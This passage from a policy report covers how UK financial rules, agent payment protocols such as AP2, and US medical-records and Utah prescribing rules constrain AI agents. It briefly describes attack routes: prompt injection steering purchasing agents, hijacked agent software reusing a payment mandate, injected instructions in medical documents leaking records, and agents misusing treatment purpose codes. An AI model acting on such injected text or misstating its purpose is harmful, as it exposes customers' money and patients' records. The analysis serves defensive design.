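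Whether the senior manager is also at fault depends on the precautions they took. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* advises firms to keep evidence of who owns each AI-enabled process, who approved it before deployment, how they control changes to it, and how they monitor it and escalate problems. A manager who required tests of every model update, and had staff independently decide a sample of claims each week, would have a good defence even though the error got through. Relying on the supplier's assurances probably wouldn't be a good defence.

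The regime therefore makes a senior manager responsible for the design of the approval process, as well as for the decisions made through it. This offers partial protection against the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame. If the insurer had sent each handler hundreds of unreadable approval requests a day, the FCA could ask the senior manager why. But the FCA's conduct rules also require most other staff to work with due skill, care and diligence, so a handler who approved claims without reading them could also be held responsible.

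Mills (2026) argues in *The Mills Review* that personal accountability has a further benefit: if only firms faced penalties, a firm racing to adopt AI could treat fines as a cost of growth. The FCA's board commissioned the review from Sheldon Mills, an outgoing official, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

Senior managers find it harder to exercise responsibility for a system their firm has bought from a supplier. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), the banking trade body's response to a regulators' consultation, explains that firms must validate suppliers' models to the same standard as their own, but that suppliers may not provide enough documentation. Banks may also have little power to change a large technology company's contract. A senior manager can still limit what the agent can do, or refuse to buy it. The claims manager might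 cap the agent's settlements at £200 until the supplier agrees to give notice of model updates.

### The duty to customers

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results and put problems right. The insurer owes the 2,000 underpaid customers the same duty whether an agent or a person misread their policies. Having a handler approve every settlement would not be enough to meet the Duty if the handlers kept missing the error.

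Because of the Duty, the insurer should check not only its reviewers' override rates but also whether customers with similar damage receive similar settlements and whether vulnerable customers do worse. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever they affect areas such as pricing, eligibility or customer service. Language models are particularly prone to inconsistency because small changes in wording can change their answers. Mills points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct its basis.

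A customer who thinks a settlement is too low can complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the insurer to pay. The customer does not have to prove which part of the software failed.

The Duty is harder to apply when an agent acts continuously. An agent that manages someone's savings could make thousands of small decisions over several years. Mills doubts that consent given once at the start would be enough, and warns that customers could lose money before they notice anything wrong.

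### When an agent's provider needs authorisation

These duties apply to firms inside the regulatory perimeter, which are those whose activities require FCA authorisation. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what it does, whatever technology it uses. For example, a technology company may need no authorisation for an assistant that explains how savings accounts work. It could well need authorisation for a later version that recommends investments based on the user's salary and debts, or for one that then buys those investments.

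Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, suggests that the need for a licence arises when an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging borrowing. This is a useful rule of thumb but a little too simple, because the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation also includes financial advice and financial promotions. A provider could therefore need authorisation even if its agent never handles money. The FCA warns that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and that it will use its powers against those who offer regulated services without permission.

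The regulatory perimeter in effect limits what an agent can do. A company that doesn't want to become a regulated firm has to withhold certain tools from its agent or leave the regulated steps to an authorised partner. Whenever it adds a feature, it also has to check that it is still outside the perimeter.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". In research for the Mills Review, about 26% of people said they trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Regulated firms complain that they can't give similarly personal recommendations without meeting the rules on advice. In his July 2026 report, Mills recommended that the FCA review,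 within three to six months, how people use these tools and whether the regulatory perimeter should change. He also suggested that the FCA ask the government for new powers over activities outside the perimeter.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA, is the best source on how firms use agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about agents in detail. The last column below shows the percentages as approximate numbers of firms.

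| Agents the firm has deployed | Share | Firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any agent | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

A firm can appear in several rows. But since 46% have agents that act within rules and only 22% have agents that need approval for certain actions, at least 24% must have agents of the first kind and none of the second. Firms seem to rely more on fixed limits than on case-by-case approval, which is sensible if the limits are tight.

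Most of these agents do low-risk work. The most common kinds help staff with office tasks or write code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. No more than 9% used or planned to use them for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, so the insurer's claims agent would be unusual.

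The survey has several limits. The 91 firms that skipped the detailed questions may use agents less than those that answered. Firms were describing their own controls to their regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The percentages count firms, not agents or customers, so the two firms with broadly autonomous agents could serve a few hundred people or several million. The Bank of England and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. They also caution against directly comparing the 86% of firms that now use AI with the 75% in the 2024 survey and the 58% in the 2022 survey.

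The figures on oversight are less reassuring than those on autonomy. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. These answers cover AI in general, but a firm that doesn't monitor its AI systems is unlikely to be controlling its agents in real time. Firms also depend more on outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

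### Where the rules come under strain

The law firm Freshfields (2026) identifies the shift from assistance to delegation as the Mills Review's central insight. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and used Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy to judge where the existing rules would become hard to apply.

| Rules | Work well | Become harder to apply | Come under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
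| Senior Managers Regime | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Regulatory perimeter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
| Operational resilience | None | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |

At level 4, people approve the agent's important actions, and at level 5 they only monitor it. Mills expects accountability to remain formally clear at level 5, but thinks a senior manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

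The review gives two differing descriptions of level 3. In one, the AI recommends and the person decides. In the other, which is closer to the original scale, the AI leads and the person gives guidance. A senior manager has much more to control under the second description, so it is less obvious that the regime would work well there.

The survey's categories don't match the review's levels either. Mills's level 5 includes agents that act within limits set in advance. Some agents that the survey describes as acting within predefined rules could fit level 5, so more than 2% of firms may already be using agents at the level where Mills expects the most difficulty. UK Finance complained in 2025 that the lack of a consistent definition of agentic AI made it hard to classify risk and discuss it with regulators.

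Some risks are too broad for any one senior manager to control. If many lenders use the same model to assess borrowers, they may all withdraw credit from the same group of people at the same time. Those people would have nowhere else to borrow, even if each lender had good controls and a sensible policy. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI tools to look for such patterns across firms, while human supervisors still decide when to intervene.

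### Proving whom an agent acts for

When a customer's agent makes a request, a bank usually can't be sure whose agent it is or what it is allowed to do, though the bank knows both about its own agents. Mills recommends that the FCA work towards a trusted agent protocol that would let firms check an agent's identity and authority.

Each agent would be linked to a customer and to a mandate, which the customer sets in advance and can revoke. If an agent asked a bank to move £5,000 out of a savings account, the bank could check that the agent was acting for the account holder, that the mandate covered a transfer of that size, and that the customer had not cancelled it. A record of the agent's authority and actions would help settle any dispute. Mills argues that data, identity, authority, execution, liability and audit have to work together, because otherwise people will have to keep approving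 things by hand. UK Finance's members also want such checks, which they call "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks banks already carry out.

A protocol like this could prove that an agent was allowed to make a transfer, but not that the transfer was a good idea. If the protocol led enough people to let agents switch their savings to whichever account has the best interest rate, money might move between banks continuously, and Mills suggests this could change how banks price savings accounts.

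The protocol is still only a recommendation. Latham & Watkins reports in the LawFuel article that the FCA is building the review's recommendations into its current work. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, technology providers and policymakers, but Stan reports that the FCA has not set a date.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Most of the industry wants to keep the existing rules. According to Mills, no firm argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime assigns accountability. But respondents wanted clearer guidance on the reasonable steps a senior manager must take, which they thought would give firms more confidence to use autonomous systems. Firms disagree about how much clarification they need. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that some of the industry group's members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios,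 while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

UK Finance supports the existing rules but says they are unclear in many ways, including on liability, consent and human oversight. It still warned in 2025 against issuing guidance too early, and asked for discussions with regulators instead. Guidance written before regulators understand agents could require the wrong controls, and firms would find it hard to ignore even if it weren't binding. But discussions mainly help the firms that take part, and a small insurer is less likely to do so than a large bank.

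UK Finance argues that a person can't realistically monitor every step an agent takes, and proposes risk-based supervision of outputs and outcomes. The evidence on approval prompts supports this for routine actions. But firms need monitoring in place before they can replace approval with it, and only about half of those in the 2026 survey reported having it.

The existing rules work best when a firm uses its own agent to serve its own customers. They make clear who is responsible, and the main uncertainty is how much control is enough. The FCA can reduce that uncertainty by publishing more examples, without any change in the law.

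The rules are much less clear when customers bring their own agent. Suppose an unregulated company's agent misinterprets a customer's request and moves her savings into an account that she can't withdraw from for five years. The bank followed an instruction that appeared to be authorised, the agent's provider may have excluded liability in its terms, and the customer never chose the account. UK Finance finds no clear framework for deciding who bears such a loss. Banks also generally have to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to scammers, unless the customers were grossly negligent. UK Finance raises the unresolved question of whether using an agent affects that test.

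Examples of good practice for banks can't settle these cases, because they don't bind the company that made the agent. Someone has to set terms that bind the customer, the bank and the agent's provider, either through a trust framework that all three join or through legislation.

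## Payments made by agents and the customer's signed mandate

Payment companies are building ways to prove what a customer has allowed her agent to buy. The customer is the approver, and she may approve a purchase days before the agent makes it. The most detailed public scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Revolut, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. On April 28, 2026, Google released version 0.2, the current version, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards.

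### What the customer signs

A mandate is a digital record of what the customer has authorised. Its cryptographic signature stops matching if anyone alters the text. The original protocol had three kinds of mandate, including, as PayPal describes them, a cart mandate for customers who are present and an intent mandate for those who are not. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two, one for the order and one for the payment. Either kind can be open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one finished order.

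| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | Price range, payees, cards and payment dates, plus a total budget for repeat purchases |
| Closed | The seller's signed order | The payee, the exact amount and the card |
| Who checks it | The seller | The company that holds the customer's card details, the card network and the seller's payment processor |

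This split helps protect the customer's privacy. An airline that knew her budget was £400 would have a reason to quote £399, so the price limit goes to the payment companies and not to the airline. The protection is weaker if the airline processes its own payments, which AP2 allows. Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the seller's signed order, so a mismatch shows if anyone tries to use an approved payment for a different order.

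When the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs the final order.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that the agent can't change what the customer sees.
3. The customer checks the order and approves it, for example with her fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates.
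4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details. If the mandate passes the checks, the credential provider returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The agent gives the seller the token and the checkout mandate. The seller compares the mandate with the order, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
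6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

If the customer will be absent, the agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants, and she then signs open mandates. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider then checks the payment against the customer's limits, and the seller checks the order.

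AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require companies to run these checks in ordinary code. A malicious web page could still lead the agent to make a poor choice, but the payment companies should refuse anything above the price limit. The limit restricts the agent much as a narrow credential restricts a coding agent.

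The protection against repeat purchases is weaker. An agent with permission for one purchase must not try a second unless it has a signed rejection of the first. AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks can refuse the second purchase but aren't required to. An attacker who took over the agent's software could use a mandate for one £390 flight to buy two.

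### A £390 fare with a £45 bag

Suppose a customer tells her agent on Monday to book one flight to Lisbon for under £400 before Friday. "Before Friday" could refer to the payment or the flight, but AP2's standard date limit covers only the payment, so the agent has to list particular flights to control the travel date. It lists the four that one airline runs on Wednesday and Thursday, and makes Thursday the last day for payment. It sets the maximum at £399.99 because AP2 accepts payments equal to the maximum. The customer approves these limits and goes to work.

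On Tuesday the agent finds one of these flights for £390. The airline charges a separate £45 for a suitcase, which brings the total to £435.

| What the agent tries to buy | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flight alone | £390 | The purchase goes through. |
| The flight and the bag in one order | £435 | The credential provider refuses, because the total is too high. |
| The flight, then the bag in a second order | £390, then £45 | The flight goes through, but the bag needs a new mandate. |
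| The flight and the bag, after the fare falls to £340 | £385 | The credential provider accepts the amount, but the airline must refuse the order because the bag is not on the list. |
| A flight on Saturday | £390 | The airline must refuse, because the flight is not on the list. |

The mandate allows the agent to spend £390 on one of these flights, but not £435. It doesn't specify whether the customer has a suitcase, so the agent could buy a fare that excludes baggage without asking her, and she would have to pay extra for the bag. If she needs to bring one, the mandate should list only fares that include it, so that the agent can't stay under the price limit by leaving it out.

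To buy the flight with the bag, the agent has to ask the customer again. It can show her the finished £435 order and have her sign closed mandates, as she would if she had been present from the start. If a seller or credential provider can't tell whether an order fits the limits, it can also return an "unresolved constraint" error, which can bring her back to decide. The seller can require her confirmation if the request is too vague. But AP2 doesn't require the agent to check with her when an order fits the limits and the agent is unsure what she wants.

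Companies could also misread the limits, because AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price in pence or cents, but one of its examples gives the amount in dollars. A company that followed the example could read a limit of 39,999 pence as £39,999.

### How card networks identify agents

AP2 limits what an agent can buy without requiring anyone to trust the agent, and leaves others to check who runs the agent. Card networks check the agent's identity first. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, requires an agent to register and pass verification before it can pay for anything.

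According to the payments company Eco, a cardholder sets limits on an agent by enrolling it through her bank. The bank asks Mastercard for a token with a maximum spend per session, a list of sellers or types of seller, and an expiry time. The agent presents this token at checkout instead of the card number, and Mastercard checks the limits before approving the payment. She can cancel the token in her bank's app.

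ATXP's *Mastercard Agent Pay*, from a rival vendor, gives a different account of how precise these limits are. It says they apply to a card or virtual account, so a company with 50 agents would need 50 virtual cards, or extra software, to give each agent its own limit. Both accounts could be right, since Eco describes a person enrolling one agent, while ATXP describes a company running many. Both firms have products to sell, so a company should test the limits with its own bank.

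Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps sellers tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Visa vets each agent and gives it a key for signing its requests, according to VentureBeat. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the seller checks the signature with the agent's public key to confirm that the request is genuine and unaltered.

| | AP2 | Mastercard Agent Pay | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol |
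| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | The mandate names the agent's key, but AP2 leaves vetting to others. | Only registered agents can pay. | Visa approves agents, and sellers check their signatures. |
| Spending limits | Price, items, sellers, dates and budget | Spend per session, sellers and expiry, according to Eco | Not part of the information that agents send to sellers |
| Card data the agent sees | A token, and a description such as the card's last four digits | A token in place of the card number | Varies, because agents can choose to carry payment data |

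A Finextra blog post explains that an agent using Visa's protocol may carry a token, or a hash of the card details it will enter in a form. An agent that fills in an ordinary payment form presumably handles the card details themselves, so Visa's approval doesn't necessarily keep the card number from the agent.

The limits Eco describes are also broader than AP2's. With a £400 limit for one airline, Agent Pay would accept the £340 fare with the £45 bag, which is probably what the customer wants. It would also accept the Saturday flight.

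Whichever scheme the agent uses, the bank that issued the card may not know what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that sellers, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments that is meant to give all three access to the customer's request.

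### Strong customer authentication

In the UK and the EU, payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that this normally requires at least two independent proofs from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). A further requirement, dynamic linking, ties the authentication to details of one transaction, such as the amount and the payee.

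A purchase with the customer present fits these rules well. She sees the airline's name and the £435 total on her phone, then confirms with her fingerprint. The trusted surface can link that confirmation to this exact payment.

Advance approval fits less well. When the customer authenticates on Monday, she knows the airline and the maximum price, but nobody knows the exact amount yet. When the agent pays £390 on Tuesday, it cannot provide a fingerprint. Freshfields suggests that a payment provider could issue a token of limited scope and duration to prove that the customer authenticated earlier. But no current rule explicitly covers authentication started by something other than a person, and Freshfields says firms may need guidance from regulators.

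A narrow mandate seems easier to defend. A mandate that names one airline and a maximum of £399.99 at least fixes the payee, while one that allows any airline fixes neither the payee nor the amount. Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) notes that the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 also require explicit consent to a payment. The regulations' provisions for standing payment authorities help only partly, because it is unclear how they apply to an agent that acts on its own in many different situations. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether agents' payments need new rules.

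McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and a European project called WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for agents' purchases. A wallet could prove that the right customer signed the mandate, but the mandate would still lack any amount that hadn't been set when she signed it.

### Who pays for the wrong flight

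UK and EU law generally requires a payment provider to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. If a fault let the agent spend £435, the customer could use her signed mandate as evidence that she had never approved more than £399.99. But Freshfields describes it as an open question who is liable when an agent exceeds a spending limit.

She is in a weaker position if the agent stays within the mandate. Suppose she told it she couldn't leave before noon, but it listed all four flights anyway and booked one at 6 a.m. for £390. She approved the list, the payment was below the maximum, and the airline provided the flight it sold. Shoppers in the UK and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, but this right does not cover flights. She will probably bear the loss unless the ticket is refundable or the agent's provider compensates her.

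Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a "durable record of consent", but they are a less complete record of what the customer wanted. Her comment about leaving after noon is in her conversation with the agent, not in the mandate. The agent's provider, the company she would be claiming against, probably holds that conversation. The agent also drafts the mandate and may leave out something she asked for, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that many people would not notice the omission before signing.

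AP2 allows two trust arrangements. In one, the customer signs the mandate with a credential from an independent issuer that the seller trusts. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate and signs it with its own key. The evidence is weaker still in this second arrangement, because if she later denies approving the purchase, the signature proves only that the provider claimed she had.

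AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss when a payment is disputed. The earlier specification included an illustrative liability table that covered an agent's wrong choices, both with and without the user's approval, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous analysis. Version 0.2 has no such table. It explains how to check the mandates and receipts as evidence, but not how a card network or court should use them to settle a dispute.

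Freshfields looks for an answer in the UK's rules on reimbursing scam victims, which cap refunds at £85,000 and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. Similar rules for agents could be expensive for banks, because agents can make many payments quickly. The comparison works best when a scammer tricks an agent into paying a fake airline, and much less well for the 6 a.m. flight, where nobody deceived the customer or her agent.

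Freshfields advises banks to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. There is a good case for making the agent's provider bear at least part of the loss when the agent ignores something the customer said. The bank sees only a valid payment of £390, while the provider can improve how the agent drafts mandates. Bearing some of the loss would give the provider a reason to make the agent ask about departure times and suitcases.

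### What is in use

The card schemes are further along than AP2's advance approval. According to Eco, Citi and US Bank were the first banks to support Agent Pay. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season* reported Mastercard's plan to enable it for all US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, then worldwide. Enabling a card doesn't show that its holder has paid through an agent. When Visa (2025) launched its protocol that October, it cited a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites, but this figure doesn't measure purchases. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, in November 2026.

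AP2's documentation still describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as something for "the near future", and its sample agents use simulated payment companies. Google already has a separate product in which an agent buys things from a shop's website when the user tells it to. AP2 initially supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later.

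Payment Expert reports that NatWest and Lloyds are running extensive pilots of agents in Britain. The Bank of England's survey showed that few firms there let their own agents initiate payments. Banks' fraud checks may block customers' agents, because many payment requests in quick succession usually suggest that someone has broken into an account. Freshfields recommends that banks also check the agent's identity and the customer's original instruction, which they can do only if they receive that information.

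The standards are still changing. According to PYMNTS, the FIDO Alliance has one working group on how people delegate actions to agents and another on payments that will develop AP2 together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. Meanwhile, companies are releasing more shopping agents, as McConvey reports in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026). A company that adopts AP2 now may have to change its systems later, as early users did when version 0.2 replaced the original mandates.

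Some banks also want a shared way to test agents before customers use them. In June 2026 the non-profit Responsible AI Institute launched TrustX for Finance, with U.S. Bank and NatWest among its founding members. BriefGlance's *As AI Takes Control of Finances, a New Blueprint for Trust Emerges* (2026) describes a sandbox where banks can test agents and sort them into risk tiers by autonomy, authority and reach, starting with commerce and payments. Such tests could check whether an agent asks about a suitcase before it books, and a mandate can't check this. The article closely follows the launch announcement and reports no test results.

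## Healthcare in the United States: access to records and prescribing in Utah

In the United States, federal privacy law and the rules of record-sharing networks set most of the limits on which parts of a patient's medical record a clinic's agent may read, and the patient has little say. State law determines who may prescribe drugs, and Utah has temporarily relaxed it for companies whose AI systems issue prescriptions. One of these systems, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and another, from Nolla Health, starts patients on acne treatments.

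### The minimum necessary standard

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main federal privacy law for medical records. Its Privacy Rule covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. The rule's minimum necessary standard, which is much like least privilege, requires them to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information they need for their purpose.

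The most important exception is for treatment. The standard doesn't apply when a provider requests records to treat a patient, or when another organisation discloses records to a provider for that purpose. Suppose a clinic's agent sends a patient's insurer evidence that she needs a knee scan. That counts as payment, so the agent should send the notes about her knee and leave out her history of depression. If the agent then gathers her records from other hospitals before her doctor changes her medication, that counts as treatment, so it may request her whole chart.

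The exception makes sense for doctors, who can't know which old record will matter. A note about an allergic reaction ten years ago could rule out a drug today. But a doctor has little time to read, which limits how many records she requests. An agent could request every available record for all of tomorrow's patients within minutes, and a malicious instruction in any of those documents might lead it to leak the rest. Because the exception removes the legal limit on the requests where an agent is likely to collect the most, the clinic has to set its own.

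The exception doesn't cover a provider's internal use of records. A hospital must still work out which staff need which kinds of information, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access to what they need. For example, it can give an AI agent that books appointments its own account, with access only to names, phone numbers and open appointment times.

The Privacy Rule defines a provider as a person or organisation that furnishes healthcare, so an agent's request qualifies for the exception only if the agent is acting for a provider. An assistant that a patient has downloaded must rely on the patient's own right to obtain her records. HIPAA covers a provider only if it sends certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically, so a company that charges patients a subscription and never bills an insurer may fall outside HIPAA. In that case, the privacy terms in the company's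 agreement with a state become more important.

### Requesting records through TEFCA

The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a national framework for sharing medical records. The US health department set it up under a 2016 law, and the first networks began exchanging records in December 2023. These networks sign the Common Agreement, and hospitals, clinics and software companies join through one of them. A clinic in Utah can then request records from a hospital in Ohio without signing a separate contract with it.

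Each request must state a permitted purpose. The six main purposes are treatment, payment, healthcare operations, public health, decisions about government benefits, and individual access, which lets patients get their own records. Members generally must answer requests for individual access and most requests for treatment, but can decline many of the others.

The requesting software states the purpose of each request by attaching a code. The Ohio hospital can check that the request came through a recognised network, but it can't check whether the patient has an appointment in Utah or whether any doctor there will read her records. The networks vet members when they join and can suspend them later for breaking the rules. An agent that attached the treatment code to every request would get more answers than one that labelled its requests accurately, at least until somebody investigated.

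Companies already disagree about whether some members have misused the treatment purpose. In January 2026 Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, which runs one of the TEFCA networks, and other companies. The plaintiffs alleged that some defendants had obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by falsely claiming to treat the patients, and had used them for other purposes, such as finding clients for law firms. Health Gorilla denied wrongdoing. Epic had made a similar complaint in 2024 about customers of Particle Health, a data company that used an older network. Particle then sued Epic, accusing it of using its market power to shut out a competitor. Even if Epic is right about the misuse, it may also benefit commercially from restricting access.

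These disputes are mainly about companies' honesty, but AI agents could misuse records even when everyone is honest. A clinic's agent could request a patient's records for treatment and later use them to choose whom to email about a new weight-loss service. The original request was legitimate, and the later use involves no new request that anyone could check. The clinic could prevent this by storing the purpose with each record and having a program check it before every later use, much as Kaptein and colleagues propose for an agent's history.

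Federal policy has mostly favoured giving software more access. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, announced that more than 60 companies had pledged to make records easier to share. Some also promised AI assistants for patients. In December 2025 the health department's technology office proposed changes to its rules on information blocking, which prohibit unreasonable interference with access to electronic records. The proposal would state explicitly that "access" and "use" include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. A hospital would find it harder to refuse a request merely because an agent had sent it. But the lawsuits give hospitals a reason to be more suspicious, and a purpose code does little to help them tell good requests from bad ones.

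### How Utah relaxes its licensing rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign an agreement that exempts a company from specified state rules for a limited time while the company tests a product. For the prescribing pilots, the state's licensing division agrees not to take action against the company for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to its safety plan. The state can't waive federal law. A company can propose its own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the licensing division must approve them, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

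| Question | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What information does the AI get? | A photo of the prescription label, pharmacy dispensing records and the patient's answers | Photos of the patient's face and the patient's answers |
| What can it prescribe? | Renewals of about 190 drugs | New prescriptions for a short list of topical acne treatments |
| Who approves before the patient gets the drug? | A physician, for the first 250 patients | Two physicians, for the first 100 patients |
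| When do physicians review every case afterwards? | For the next 1,000 patients | Up to about the 500th patient |
| What do they review after that? | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

Both schemes expand the AI's authority in stages, as the Agentic Trust Framework does, but they count patients as well as time.

### Doctronic's renewals

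Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the pilot had become public by early January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of an old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The AI matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
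3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. It refers complicated or worrying cases to a physician.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

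The drug list includes atorvastatin for cholesterol, lisinopril for blood pressure, sertraline for depression, asthma inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because people may misuse them. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are also excluded. However, the list attached to the agreement includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so "painkillers" presumably means opioids. The list also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state's description of the pilot rules out addictive substances.

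In the first stage, the agreement requires advance review for the first 250 patients in total. However, Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals for each category of medication, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, also describes 250 for each drug class. The list has at least nine categories, so a limit for each category would require at least 2,250 reviews. It would also be much safer, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would leave many drugs with one patient or none.

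### When an agent sees too little

Doctronic's critics worry that its AI has too little information about patients, whereas most of the access limits in earlier cases were meant to stop an agent from seeing too much. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have begun to fail or a hospital told her last week to stop taking one of the drugs. The patient may not know or mention these things.

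The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered three options. The state could require Doctronic either to obtain each patient's full record, for example through a TEFCA network, or to give the patient a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic only to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The Office recommended the second option because a strict requirement would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah's adults have no regular doctor, and they may need the service most.

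One of the Office's two main reasons for thinking that patients could safely decline was that other clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics may approve refill requests without much individual review. The Office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. It also conceded that past records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which Doctronic's drugs treat.

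The other reason was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests. The memorandum explains that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, and it mentions thyroid tests as useful information in a full record. The Office also proposed requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list. For some of these drugs, a full record could easily change the decision.

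After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Office proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which help prevent blood clots, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new interacting drugs and planned surgery. If the patient answers yes to anything, a physician should decide. The first refill should last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about 90 days, another review every six months, and current laboratory results on file.
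- The AI should not renew short courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.

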